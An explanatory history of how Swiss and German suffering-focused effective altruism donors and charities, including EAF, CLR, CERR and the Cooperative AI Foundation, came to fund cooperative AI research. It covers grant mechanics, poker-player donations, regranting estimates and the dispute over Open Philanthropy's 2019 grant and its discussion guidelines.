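# How suffering-focused donors came to fund cooperative AI research

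## What are suffering risks and cooperative AI, and which organisations connect them?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any that has existed so far. Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems and the people using them can reach mutually beneficial outcomes and avoid conflict. Concern about s-risks comes from moral philosophy, while cooperative AI draws mostly on computer science and game theory. A small circle of donors and charity founders with roots in Switzerland and Germany, who worried most about extreme future suffering, became the first large funder of cooperative AI research when a Swiss foundation committed $15 million to it in 2021.

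### The ideas

One example of an s-risk is a future in which computer programs can feel pain and companies run billions of copies of them at work that distresses them. Nobody wants the programs to suffer, but they are cheap to copy, so their total suffering could exceed all the pain in the history of life on Earth. People who study s-risks don't generally claim that such a future is likely; they argue that the stakes justify some work on it even at low odds. An s-risk differs from a risk of human extinction because a world without people contains no human suffering. A person can therefore coherently think that some futures would be worse than human extinction.

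Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness. Given a choice between sparing one person a year of severe pain and bringing many happy people into existence, a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, will choose the births if there are enough of them. Someone with a suffering-focused view will tend to choose relieving the pain, and on the strictest versions will do so regardless of the number of happy lives. Milder versions only give suffering extra weight. Classical utilitarians can worry about s-risks too, since they would also consider suffering on that scale a disaster, so a grant to an s-risk charity is weak evidence about the donor's ethics.

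A small game illustrates the kind of problem that cooperative AI researchers study. Two companies fish the same lake, and each lets an AI agent set its catch. If both agents hold back, each company earns 3. If both fish as hard as they can, the stock shrinks and each company earns 1. If only one holds back, its company earns 0 and the rival earns 4. Fishing hard pays better whatever the other agent does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so if each agent maximises its own company's earnings, both companies earn 1 when they could have earned 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A researcher in cooperative AI might look for ways to let the agents make promises they cannot break, or build a test environment that measures how often agents reach the better result.

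The Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity established with the $15 million, uses the term "cooperative intelligence" for the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations. It acknowledges that nobody has yet determined exactly what those skills are, and warns that many of them can also be used to cause harm. For example, an agent that can commit to a fishing quota can also commit to emptying the lake unless its rival pays. The foundation therefore says it wants "differential progress", meaning faster progress on abilities that raise welfare in many settings than on abilities that also serve deception or coercion.

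### The organisations

Most of the organisations in this history developed in or near effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The organisations' roles overlap, and a single charity may take donations, run research and make grants in the same year.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a Swiss charity that raised donations, passed some of them on and hosted its own research. It stopped operating in 2025, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. EAF was separate from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which began in Oxford.

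The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a London charity that researches s-risks from AI. It began as a project inside EAF and EAF's predecessors. CLR reports that volunteers did all the work in its first year, 2013, and that it spent $28,422 in 2014. It now relies on gifts from individuals and from several of the funders below, and it also gives grants to outside researchers.

The Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), now called Macroscopic Ventures, is a funder that makes both grants and investments. Ruairí Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded it in Switzerland in 2019, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* from Manifund, a website that channels donations to charitable projects. Its wealth came from cryptocurrency. In Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* profile, it describes its research as a way to work out its own priorities.

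The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), founded with a funding commitment from CERR, supports academics with research grants, PhD fellowships and workshops. It also employs a few research analysts.

Open Philanthropy is by far the largest funder here. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its staff find and assess grants, and Tuna and Moskovitz supply most of the money. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, it said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

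The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019, recommends grants to donors, who decide whether to fund them. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in SFF's main 2026 round, so Moskovitz's money can now reach a charity through either SFF or Open Philanthropy.

Several of these bodies have changed their names or legal form, some more than once. The date of CERR's first change comes from the *Polaris Ventures* entry in the wiki on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. This report has no exact date for the second change, but editors were using the newest name in the wiki's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry by 26 March 2025. Similarly, CLR's name was in use by December 2020, the date of a plan that has the name in its title and that an editor cites in the wiki's edit history.

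| Date | Before | After | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2016 | GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland | Effective Altruism Foundation | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| By December 2020 | Foundational Research Institute | Center on Long-Term Risk | EA Forum |
| End of 2021 | CLR as a project of EAF | CLR as an independent UK charity | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| July 2022 | Center for Emerging Risk Research | Polaris Ventures | EA Forum |
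| By March 2025 | Polaris Ventures | Macroscopic Ventures | EA Forum |
| 2025 | Effective Altruism Foundation | Ceased operations | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving |

CAIF and SFF still had their original names in 2026.

### How a grant reaches a researcher

A computer scientist at a university who wants to study bargaining between AI agents could receive CERR money through CAIF, even if the people who made the fortune behind CERR have never heard of her. CERR's staff mostly look for projects themselves, and Manifund notes that the foundation, under its present name, leaves most unsolicited proposals unanswered. Once the staff choose CAIF, they commit a sum to it. CAIF then publishes a call for proposals, and the computer scientist applies. CAIF's staff assess her project's importance, tractability and neglectedness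 (whether somebody would do the work anyway). If they approve it, the money usually goes to her university, which pays her or her students.

Applicants to SFF normally have to win a small, fast "Speculation Grant" before SFF considers their applications in full. A panel of evaluators, called recommenders, then studies and discusses the applications. For every applicant, each recommender draws up a marginal utility function, which estimates how much good the next dollar would do given how much money the applicant already has. The donor draws up similar functions for how far to defer to each recommender. Software combines the two sets of functions into proposed sums, which Tallinn could still adjust in 2024.

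The Survival and Flourishing Fund can recommend a grant without agreement from a majority of its recommenders. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes a recommendation of $538,000 for the AI Objectives Institute. A panel of three recommenders allotted $419,000 of this, and $119,000 came from a simulated recommender that averages everyone's estimates. The other nine recommenders sat on two panels that allotted the institute nothing.

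The money may then go to yet another organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tells applicants that it will not recommend money for an independent researcher without a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers funds for a project that lacks charitable status. SFF's list of recommendations names "Effective Altruism Foundation, Inc." as the receiving charity for CLR's 2021 grant and CLR itself for the later ones, so a search only for payments to CLR would miss the 2021 grant.

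### Commitments, payments, endowments and regrants

A commitment is a promise of money, which the donor may pay over several years or in stages, or may never pay in full. The $15 million that CERR announced in May 2021 was a commitment. CERR could hardly have paid it by then, because the Cooperative AI Foundation still described itself as a "forthcoming" charity.

A recommendation from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is weaker than most commitments. Of the $19.01 million that SFF recommended in 2024, $3.99 million had already gone out as Speculation Grants by the time of the announcement, and $15.02 million had not. SFF cautioned that some of the grants "might not happen". Manifund reports that in October 2026 SFF publicly withdrew a recommendation it had announced a few days earlier, after the researcher had received a Speculation Grant.

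A matching pledge is weaker still, because the donor pays only if the charity first raises money elsewhere. In the worked example in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, an imaginary institute asks for $35,000 outright and two dollars of matching money for every dollar it raises, and SFF recommends $100,000. The institute gets $35,000 as an ordinary grant, but must raise $32,500 from outside donors before its deadline to collect the other $65,000. SFF calls these pledges non-binding and marks them with a special sign in its list of grants. Anyone who adds up the list without separating them will count money that may never arrive.

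Strictly, an endowment is capital that a charity invests to fund itself from the returns. A charity that invests $10 million at 4 per cent can spend $400,000 a year indefinitely, whereas spending the same sum as an ordinary grant over five years would give it $2 million a year and then nothing. People in this field use the word loosely. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) calls its founding money both a "commitment" and an "endowment", and the editors of the EA Forum wiki call it a "grant" and an "endowment" in consecutive sentences. These terms therefore don't establish whether CAIF invests the capital or spends it.

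Regranting means passing donated money on to another charity, usually for tax reasons. A German donor who gives directly to a charity in London may get no deduction, so she gives to a German charity that forwards the money. If she gives $100,000, both charities record it as income, and anyone who adds their income together will count $200,000. Grants between foundations can be double-counted in the same way, and Manifund warns that some sums in its table of funders may appear in more than one row.

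### The records

Grant databases are the most convenient record, but they are less complete than they look. SFF's list gives the donor, the project, the sum and the receiving charity, but the stated purpose is nearly always "general support", which doesn't show what research followed. Open Philanthropy's public database has gaps. For 2025, Manifund found $324.3 million there under the main AI fund, whereas the organisation said it had committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone. A $160 million grant it announced in July 2026 was also missing.

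Charity accounts are better for totals, since they normally cover money actually received and spent, but they often give little detail about who gave it. CLR's finances are also hard to track over time. Up to the end of 2021 they are included in EAF's reports, in Swiss francs, and for 2018 EAF combined them into a category called "EAF core". The simple budgets CLR publishes for later years show planned spending, which can differ from actual spending.

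Forum posts often contain reasoning that databases and accounts omit, because staff write them to explain a decision or ask for donations, but those purposes also make the posts one-sided. Wiki entries on the EA Forum can be revised, and the edit history shows CERR's founding year changing from 2020 to 2019. The forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry links to a 2024 post about a $6 million endowment for a New York University programme and lists that programme among the foundation's past grantees. The endowment and the foundation's grant may well be the same gift, but neither the entry nor the post's title confirms this.

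There are few press reports on this subject to provide an outside view. Journalists who cover large gifts tend to repeat the announced figure and seldom see the underlying agreement. Even the *Nature* article that announced CAIF in May 2021 was a commentary, and its lead author, Allan Dafoe, was one of the charity's prospective trustees.

None of these records can directly show a grant's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money. If CAIF pays for a doctoral student who would otherwise have written the same thesis on a university stipend, the database entry and the accounts look the same as if the thesis had depended on CAIF. Estimating this effect requires other evidence, such as what alternatives the student had and who else was funding similar work at the time.

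## Who were the early Swiss and German donors?

Before any large foundation supported it, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) relied on donations from individuals, most of whom its reports don't name. The donors who went public were mainly professional poker players, and most of their money went to other charities. Thousands of people also donated through EAF to get a tax deduction, and most of that money went to other charities too. A much smaller group funded the research on s-risks.

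### Pledges and a few large gifts

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) took over the work of two associations in Basel at the end of 2015. According to its accounts page, individual donations made up 93% of income in 2013 and membership fees the other 7%. About 70% of that year's spending was grants to other organisations, and about 25% went to Sentience Politics, a project that campaigned for animals.

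*ANBI Information*, an undated notice for Dutch donors from the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), says that most of the charity's funding came from supporters who had pledged a percentage of their income, and that it had no significant institutional donors. In its plans for 2019, EAF wrote that it relied on "a very small number of donors for 80% of our funding". Both statements can be true, since rich people can also pledge a share of their income. A year later, EAF was offering to set up donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor recommends grants over time) for sympathetic donors who gave at least $100,000 over two years, so it evidently hoped for gifts of that size.

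Judging by the accounts, the push towards s-risk research seems to have come more from the people running EAF than from donors who named a purpose. In 2016 donors gave EAF CHF 372,375 for specified projects, only 14% of it for the Foundational Research Institute, as CLR was then called. Donors gave another CHF 877,918 without restrictions, and the board put half of it into the institute. The board said it had taken donors' preferences into account, so this may not have gone against anybody's wishes. Excluding grants to other organisations, research accounted for about 10% of spending in 2014, 18% of spending in 2015 and 39% of donations received in 2016. By December 2018 EAF no longer let donors earmark gifts for one project, though it was willing to make exceptions for large gifts.

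### Poker players

*Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities* (Goldstein, 2014), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes how the poker connection began. Adriano Mannino, a Swiss philosopher and co-founder of EAF, wanted donors who would accept that some charities do far more good than others. Liv Boeree, a professional poker player who had once won $1.6 million, had been asking herself what she contributed to the world. Mutual friends put them in touch, they had dinner in Switzerland, and in 2014 they and a few others launched Raising for Effective Giving (REG). The EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving* entry names Boeree, Igor Kurganov, Phil Gruissem and Stefan Huber as the founders.

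Players who joined REG promised at least 2% of their winnings. Martin Jacobson wore a REG patch when he won the World Series of Poker in 2014, which meant a gift of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Donations tied to winnings are erratic, however, and Boeree told Goldstein she had had no poker winnings to give away since the launch. REG's recommendations at the time included charities that treated children for worms or handed out bed nets against malaria. Someone who joined in 2014 was therefore signing up to fight global poverty, and may never have heard of s-risks.

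In 2017 three players, Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley and Dan Smith, offered $1 million to match donations to ten organisations. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety and reported reaching its cap of $300,000 in matching money (MIRI, 2017). Smith and other players ran a bigger campaign in 2018, the Double Up Drive, which REG administered. It opened with $940,000 for eight charities with near-term aims, such as GiveDirectly and the Massachusetts Bail Fund, and $200,000 from Aaron Merchak for MIRI and REG, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). An anonymous sponsor added $150,000. Tom Crowley then won a fantasy sports championship and added half of his winnings, $1.127 million, to the pool. The money ran out a day before the deadline, and Martin Crowley matched the last day's donations. In all, the players matched over $2.7 million.

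In its review of its 2018 fundraising, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) recorded $5,437,174 from the drive but took credit for only $3,251,377, estimating that the charities would have received the rest anyway. It counted all of the players' matching money, reasoning that they had learned about effective altruism through REG, and about a fifth of what other donors gave. For the larger of these other donors, staff looked at past gifts and asked the donors and charities what would have happened without the match. They did less to test the assumption about the players. EAF acknowledged that some players would probably have come across effective altruism another way, but thought the effect was minor.

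EAF made a similar adjustment for the whole year. REG registered roughly $7.5 million in 2018, and EAF estimated that poker players would not otherwise have donated $5,160,435 of it. After subtracting expenses and the value of staff time, EAF put the net effect at $4,941,930. About 34% of the $5,160,435, or $1.75 million, went to longtermist charities, meaning those concerned mainly with the far future. That category is much wider than s-risks; MIRI, for example, is a longtermist charity but not an s-risk charity. Of the money EAF raised for other charities in 2018 through REG and regranting, 40% was for global health and development, 32% for the long-term future and 23% for animals.

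### Why $2.5 million of regranting added so little

EAF also offered regranting free of charge, to donors in Switzerland from 2014 and later to donors in Germany and the Netherlands. In 2018 it handled 5,867 donations worth $2,494,210, an average of about $425. Donors had to trust EAF because it could not legally commit to forwarding a gift to the charity they had chosen. EAF wrote that it had always given donors' wishes great weight.

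Most of these donors would have given something without the deduction. To estimate how much, EAF used a simple model in which A is the amount people gave, t is the tax rate on the last part of their income and C is the amount they would have given with no deduction. It assumed a price elasticity of −1, so that making a donation 1% more expensive reduces giving by about 1%, and arrived at

C = A × √(1 − t)

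Suppose a German donor with a 33% tax rate gives $100. The deduction saves her $33, so the gift costs her $67. According to the formula, she would have given about $82 without the deduction, so the service added $18. EAF used rates of 17% for Switzerland, 38% for the Netherlands and zero for all other countries. Using the model, EAF attributed 15.5% of all the money donated to the service, and later rounded the result to $400,000.

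| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Donations regranted in 2018 | $2,494,210 |
| Given anyway, by EAF's estimate | −$2,108,601 |
| Additional donations | $385,609 |
| Expenses | −$102,758 |
| Opportunity cost of staff time | −$225,000 |
| Net effect | $57,851 |

The opportunity cost is the second-largest deduction, after the money people would have given anyway. It is the amount staff could have donated if they had taken very well-paid jobs instead, which EAF estimated at $250,000 per full-time position. EAF never paid this cost, and in cash terms the service had a net gain of $282,851.

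EAF wrote that it was not very confident in its method, and the formula looks wrong. It treats the donor's whole outlay as the "price" of giving, whereas economists normally use the cost of giving one more dollar, which is 67 cents for the German donor. On that definition, an elasticity of −1 means that she spends the same amount after tax either way. She gives $100 with the deduction and $67 without it, so the service adds $33. Making the same correction for all three countries raises the additional donations to between $690,000 and $740,000, and the net effect to between $360,000 and $410,000. EAF also suspected that its estimate was too low, because some donors would have switched to a less effective charity that was deductible at home if the service hadn't existed. So the $57,851 shouldn't be taken as a precise measurement. But even the corrected figure is only about a sixth of the sum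 that passed through EAF's accounts.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) announced in *Effektiv Spenden takes over EAF’s donation regranting service* (2020) that it was handing the service to Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform that Sebastian Schwiecker had launched in 2019. EAF stopped taking donations for other charities from German donors at the end of 2020 and from Swiss donors a year later. By then it had processed over 28,000 donations from more than 6,000 donors, worth over €19 million. It also stopped actively promoting REG in 2021.

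### From animals and poverty to AI

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) closed, finished or handed over most of its other work between 2017 and 2019. Its *Annual Review 2017* reports that Sentience Politics and the Sentience Institute became independent that year, while EAF started a project on wild animal suffering. That project merged into the Wild Animal Initiative in January 2019. EAF passed its community building in the German-speaking countries to the Centre for Effective Altruism and to local groups. EAF's ballot initiative in Zurich led the city to raise its development budget from $3 million to $8 million a year, an annual increase about five times EAF's own 2020 budget.

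Mannino resigned as president and board member of the Effective Altruism Foundation during these years. In its announcement, the foundation gave strategic differences as one of several reasons.

Besides believing that s-risks were more neglected, the staff had practical reasons for turning away from fundraising. In 2018 they spent about 100 hours looking for donors in the blockchain community and another 100 hours on wealthy Germans, and neither effort brought in a major donation. They concluded that it was particularly hard to persuade donors outside effective altruism to support work on s-risks from AI. They also thought that money had become less scarce within the movement. Their fundraising methods suited established charities, but they now wanted to fund individual scholars and little-known research groups. EAF listed its slowness to act on this mismatch among its mistakes of 2018.

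EAF moved from Basel to Berlin, where by 2018 it shared offices with Benckiser Stiftung Zukunft, a large German foundation. In 2019 it moved its headquarters to London to be closer to other researchers there and in Oxford, and to hire and keep staff more easily. Some supporters objected, and EAF admitted that it had explained the decision poorly. The Swiss foundation's legal seat stayed in Basel.

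London was expensive for the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). In its review of 2019, EAF budgeted $994,000 for 2020 and expected to employ the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff, compared with a budget of $925,000 for 12 in 2019. The cost per position rose from about $77,000 to $134,000, partly because EAF no longer had free office space in Berlin. In November 2019 it had $1,305,000 in reserves, enough for 15 months, and it asked donors for $185,000 to extend that to 18 months, or $700,000 to reach 24. By then EAF no longer relied only on individual donors, since Open Philanthropy had awarded it $1 million over two years.

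Even after the change of course, the Swiss foundation gave most of the money it spent to others. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Standard form publication requirement General ANBI*, a Dutch filing for 2021 that includes the previous year's figures, lists the Swiss foundation's 2020 expenses as €8.6 million, of which €6.7 million was grants and donations. The s-risk project within that foundation took in CHF 1,096,542 the same year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Profit and Loss*.

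### The EAF Fund

In November 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) opened a fund to pay for s-risk research outside the organization. Lukas Gloor, Brian Tomasik and Jonas Vollmer managed it and decided on grants by simple majority. EAF's *Launching the EAF Fund* gives the opening balance as $68,638. By then the fund had granted $26,000 to Rethink Priorities, mainly for a survey of effective altruists' views on population ethics, and $27,450 to the philosophy student Daniel Kokotajlo, so that he could do research instead of teaching.

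Some poker money probably reached this fund. Until late December, donors could have their gifts to it matched under its former name, the REG Fund. MIRI listed REG as one of the two charities for which Merchak had put up his $200,000. Vollmer expected more money from individual effective altruists and perhaps from other large donors. By the following July the fund had about $800,000, but EAF did not publish a breakdown by donor.

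The Effective Altruism Foundation's *First application round of the EAF Fund* invited proposals on some unusual topics, including "surrogate goals" and "program games". An AI system with a surrogate goal would care about something extra and harmless, in the hope that anyone threatening the system would target that instead of something terrible. In a program game, each player is a computer program that can read the other's code before it acts. EAF hoped that this transparency could help AI systems cooperate. It expected the call to suit mainly people who already knew its work.

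The round produced six grants worth $221,306.

| Recipient | Purpose | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Arif Ahmed, University of Cambridge | A year free of teaching to work on decision theory | $81,503 |
| Tobias Pulver | Master's degree, as a step into AI governance | $63,456 |
| Wild Animal Initiative | Long-term approach to wild-animal welfare | $39,200 |
| Miles Tidmarsh and three colleagues | Model of cooperation in technology races | $20,000 |
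| Jaime Sevilla | Model of when actions are urgent | $12,147 |
| Riley Harris | Summer schools and conferences | $5,000 |

Another $600,000 stayed in the fund. EAF said this was partly because it had not filled a post for a grantmaking analyst, but the explanations in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* suggest that suitable projects were also scarce. The managers did not think the Wild Animal Initiative's research served the fund's main priorities, and approved it partly because so much money was available. They gave Tidmarsh's team $20,000 of the $75,000 it had requested and encouraged it to consider other lines of research. They doubted that Sevilla's approach would yield significant new insights, and funded him partly to support his career. In its end-of-year review, EAF advised people who wanted to give to the fund to support EAF itself instead, because the fund could not use much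 more money.

Nearly half of the $221,306 went to recipients with past ties to EAF. Pulver was a former staff member, and the Wild Animal Initiative had absorbed the project that EAF once housed. The managers disclosed both connections. Two of the three had worked with Pulver, and they argued that grants within their existing network were particularly cost-effective because they already knew the people. That argument is reasonable for a fund with no analyst, but favoring people they know makes it harder for strangers to get money.

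The fund, now called the CLR Fund, has listed 46 grants from September 2018 to March 2026, some much larger than those in the first round. In 2021 it gave the University of Michigan $251,060, more than the whole first round, for the computer scientist Michael Wellman's work on AI agents that bargain. Wellman was an established academic from outside the circle, and the fund's managers disagreed about the merit of his line of research. The fund also gave $144,579 for the graduate studies of Johannes Treutlein, another former staff member, and $100,000 for those of Caspar Oesterheld. It does not make grants to CLR itself. Since the start of 2025 it has listed only three grants, the largest for $5,000.

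### The end of EAF, and what it left behind

EAF kept paying some of the fund's grants, on CLR's advice, until 2024. The Effective Altruism Foundation in Basel has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024. Its German sister association in Berlin, which has the same English name, was inactive by 2025. On its closing page, EAF encourages supporters to back CLR, which it describes as carrying on a similar mission.

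The liquidator in Basel, Daniel Kestenholz, is one of the four founders of the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR). The other three also had roles at the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). Vollmer was its co-executive director, David Althaus sat on its board and became its president, and Ruairí Donnelly chaired it in 2021 and 2022. CERR also became one of EAF's donors. When the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) separated from EAF, it drew on the same people. In December 2021, its five trustees included Vollmer and the later fund managers Stefan Torges, Linh Chi Nguyen and Tobias Baumann.

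EAF also built contacts outside its own circle. In May 2019 it held a workshop near San Francisco where 21 researchers from institutions such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI discussed how to prevent the worst outcomes from AI. The participants estimated that attending had been about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Those estimates may be too high if people had just enjoyed the workshop, but the attendance list shows that a charity with a handful of staff could attract researchers from the leading laboratories.

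The circle shared a view of what to fund before it had a foundation. When EAF launched its fund in 2018, it made decision theory a first-tier priority, because it thought conflicts between AI systems could cause suffering on a huge scale and wanted to make cooperation between them more likely. EAF's 2019 research agenda also dealt with conflict and cooperation. Vollmer helped manage the fund and found CERR, so CERR did not need an outside adviser to tell it about this kind of work. But he and his co-founders had worked together at EAF for years, and the grant records can't show which of them first thought of funding it.

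## What did Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant pay for, and did it come with conditions?

In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) $1 million over two years for research and general operations. In the preceding months, EAF and Nick Beckstead, one of the two Open Philanthropy staff who investigated the grant, had each written guidelines on how to discuss the far future. EAF later said publicly that it expected its guidelines to interest large funders, and gave this grant as an example. No published document shows that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of the grant.

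### What the money was for

Open Philanthropy said that it also valued preventing suffering, but that EAF's work was speculative and could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully. It had so far "felt ambivalent" about EAF's work for these reasons, although it felt unambiguously positive about some of the projects. EAF staff reviewed this description before Open Philanthropy published it.

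A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to focus more on objectives that different value systems share. For example, someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering and someone who mainly wants a large and happy future can both want to prevent a war between AI systems, though they may disagree about how bad it would be if humanity died out. Open Philanthropy classed the grant as support for the effective altruism community, so someone searching its AI safety grants could easily miss it.

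According to EAF, the grant was for its research, general operations and grantmaking. These terms are so broad that nobody outside EAF can trace the money to a particular paper or salary. The grant probably didn't steer EAF towards conflict between AI systems, which was already a priority in 2018.

Spread evenly, the grant came to $500,000 a year, about half of the Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF's) $994,000 budget for 2020. That was a large share for a charity that had depended on a handful of donors. But EAF held $1.4 million at the end of 2018, enough for 18 months, and told undecided donors that its improved finances were a reason to give elsewhere that year. The grant is better seen as paying for growth than for survival. In 2020 the charity, by then operating as the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), hired six people for its research team, according to CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review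 of 2020*. Its reserves still fell to $950,000 by October 2020, and its budget for 2021 rose to $1.83 million.

### Two documents on how to discuss the future

EAF wrote its guidelines first, in March 2019. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, worried about people who hold three beliefs at once:

- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
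- People should maximise expected value as they themselves see it, even against common-sense rules and the views of nearly everyone else.
- People should take their explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Somebody who believes all this might try to cause human extinction to prevent future suffering. The authors thought such an attempt would very probably fail or backfire, and could well increase suffering. They already discouraged people from acting alone against everyone else's views, and they considered taking ideas seriously part of effective altruism, so pessimism about the future was the belief they could do most to stop spreading. They also noted that most researchers who work on reducing suffering expect the future to be very positive, and choose this work because of their ethics or because so few others do it.

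In response, Beckstead (2019) wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* for the larger group of effective altruists who write about longtermism, mostly with human extinction in mind. He asked them to pay more attention to the concerns of people with suffering-focused views.

| | EAF's guidelines | Beckstead's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasise | Practical ways to reduce s-risks; cooperation and compromise | The chance that the future contains great suffering even if humanity survives; ways to improve the future besides preventing extinction |
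| Acknowledge | The best arguments against suffering-focused views, and how many effective altruists accept them | Assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject, such as that future lives will be good on average |
| Avoid | Discussing how the future could be bad overall; vivid descriptions of suffering without context | Giving the impression that the future will be near-ideal if humanity survives |
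| Literature | Texts to consider citing, including Beckstead's doctoral thesis | Four texts on s-risks, recommended by EAF, for authors to read |
| Named endorsers | None | Five organisations and four individuals |

Five organisations endorsed Beckstead's guidelines: Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The individual endorsers were Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman, all influential writers on the far future. EAF's document credits feedback from "various community members and several EA organizations" but does not name them.

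Beckstead asked authors to mention, where appropriate, ideas for reducing astronomical harms, such as approaches to AI alignment designed to limit the damage if something goes wrong. He put this request in bold because it was especially important to EAF. Authors were to do this only if they felt comfortable and thought it could help, if the audience was likely to be receptive, and if they followed EAF's guidelines. He also suggested that anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism ask Vollmer, Lukas Gloor or someone else familiar with s-risks for comments.

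Both documents put honesty ahead of cooperation when an author can't reconcile the two. They also share a largely identical passage that rejects serious violence in the name of doing good. This rule would forbid robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a noble cause but not lying to donors, which isn't violent. Beckstead added that many acts outside the rule were still wrong. He asked readers to contact Claire Zabel, the other investigator of EAF's grant, or Julia Wise at the Centre for Effective Altruism about people who advocated violence.

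At first neither document was public, and readers needed permission to pass them on. EAF published them around the end of 2019.

### Are the requests equal?

If a writer planned an essay arguing that the future will probably contain more suffering than happiness, EAF would encourage her to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks instead, or to circulate the essay privately among researchers. If she went ahead, EAF would want her to go "beyond academic norms" in presenting the other side. If the essay's central claim was that causing extinction would be praiseworthy, EAF would ask her to reconsider publishing it. These requests covered blogs, social media and talks as well as scholarly publications.

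Another author plans an essay arguing that preventing extinction is humanity's most important task. Beckstead would ask him to add that the survivors might face a terrible future and that his conclusion depends on future lives being good on average, but nobody would ask him to change the topic.

A reader raised this imbalance in the comments on EAF's review of 2019. The reader argued that people who give happiness and suffering equal weight already think s-risks would be terrible, so mentioning s-risks does little to weaken their case, while EAF was expecting suffering-focused authors to undermine their own views. Vollmer replied that both documents ask authors to mention moral uncertainty and the other side's main arguments, and that he thought balanced writing would win over more effective altruists. The reader then conceded that the exchange might be fair anyway, because Beckstead was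 asking authors to discuss practical concerns they might not otherwise have. An author who expects happiness to far outweigh suffering would otherwise have little reason to dwell on s-risks.

The requests seem unequal, since only suffering-focused authors were asked to consider leaving out a central belief. EAF justifies the difference by arguing that this belief is more dangerous, because a pessimist can see extinction as a solution. But classical utilitarianism could also, in principle, justify killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. Beckstead partly addressed this by warning that combining consequentialism with matters of "cosmic" importance raises the risk of extremism, and he suggested readings on moral uncertainty and on keeping one's word. He did not suggest that authors say less about the enormous value of a populated future.

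### Knutsson's criticism

Simon Knutsson, a philosopher, had worked at EAF's Foundational Research Institute and was a doctoral student at Stockholm University in 2019. Stefan Torges, then EAF's co-executive director, sent him both documents on 18 July. Knutsson objected and on 29 July proposed that the institute remove him from its website. In October he published a long essay, *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them* (Knutsson 2019), that gave the grant and the guidelines as perhaps his most important example.

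His most serious claim is that the grant may have depended on the guidelines. He gathered this from a conversation with an EAF manager, whom he neither names nor quotes. He also gathered from a conversation that Beckstead was involved in the part of EAF's document that discourages pessimism. Someone told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed the guidelines. He understood them to be binding on people EAF employed or funded.

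The messages he quotes are firmer evidence. When Torges sent the documents, he called them a "coordinated effort" and accepted that EAF would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". He thought this was worthwhile because more widely read texts would now take EAF's perspective into account.

On 26 July Torges also asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of "The World Destruction Argument", a paper that a journal had already accepted. The paper challenges moral views like Beckstead's. Knutsson refused, and Torges didn't pursue the matter. That day Torges also asked whether he could tell "Nick" that Knutsson was uncomfortable endorsing the guidelines as an academic. Torges compared this discomfort to reservations at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Knutsson presumed Nick was Beckstead. If so, Torges thought Beckstead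 would want to know whether Knutsson, a doctoral student in Stockholm, supported the guidelines.

Knutsson doubts that fear of violence was the whole motive. He suspects Beckstead may have seen the grant as a chance to suppress ethical views that compete with Beckstead's own. This is speculation, and Knutsson offers no statement by Beckstead to support it. He also writes that he doesn't mean to suggest anyone at EAF had malicious intent, and that Torges seemed to want to help those who suffer.

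Knutsson put his questions to both Open Philanthropy and EAF. He reports that Open Philanthropy's communications officer replied that it had nothing to add to its public description of the grant. Torges first said he couldn't share further information, then that EAF wasn't interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Knutsson also wrote to Beckstead in January 2020 and had seen no reply by the end of the month. Organisations can have many reasons for not answering a hostile critic, so these refusals are only weak evidence that the grant came with a condition. Still, by Knutsson's account, Open Philanthropy didn't deny that there was a condition, though it could have done so in a sentence.

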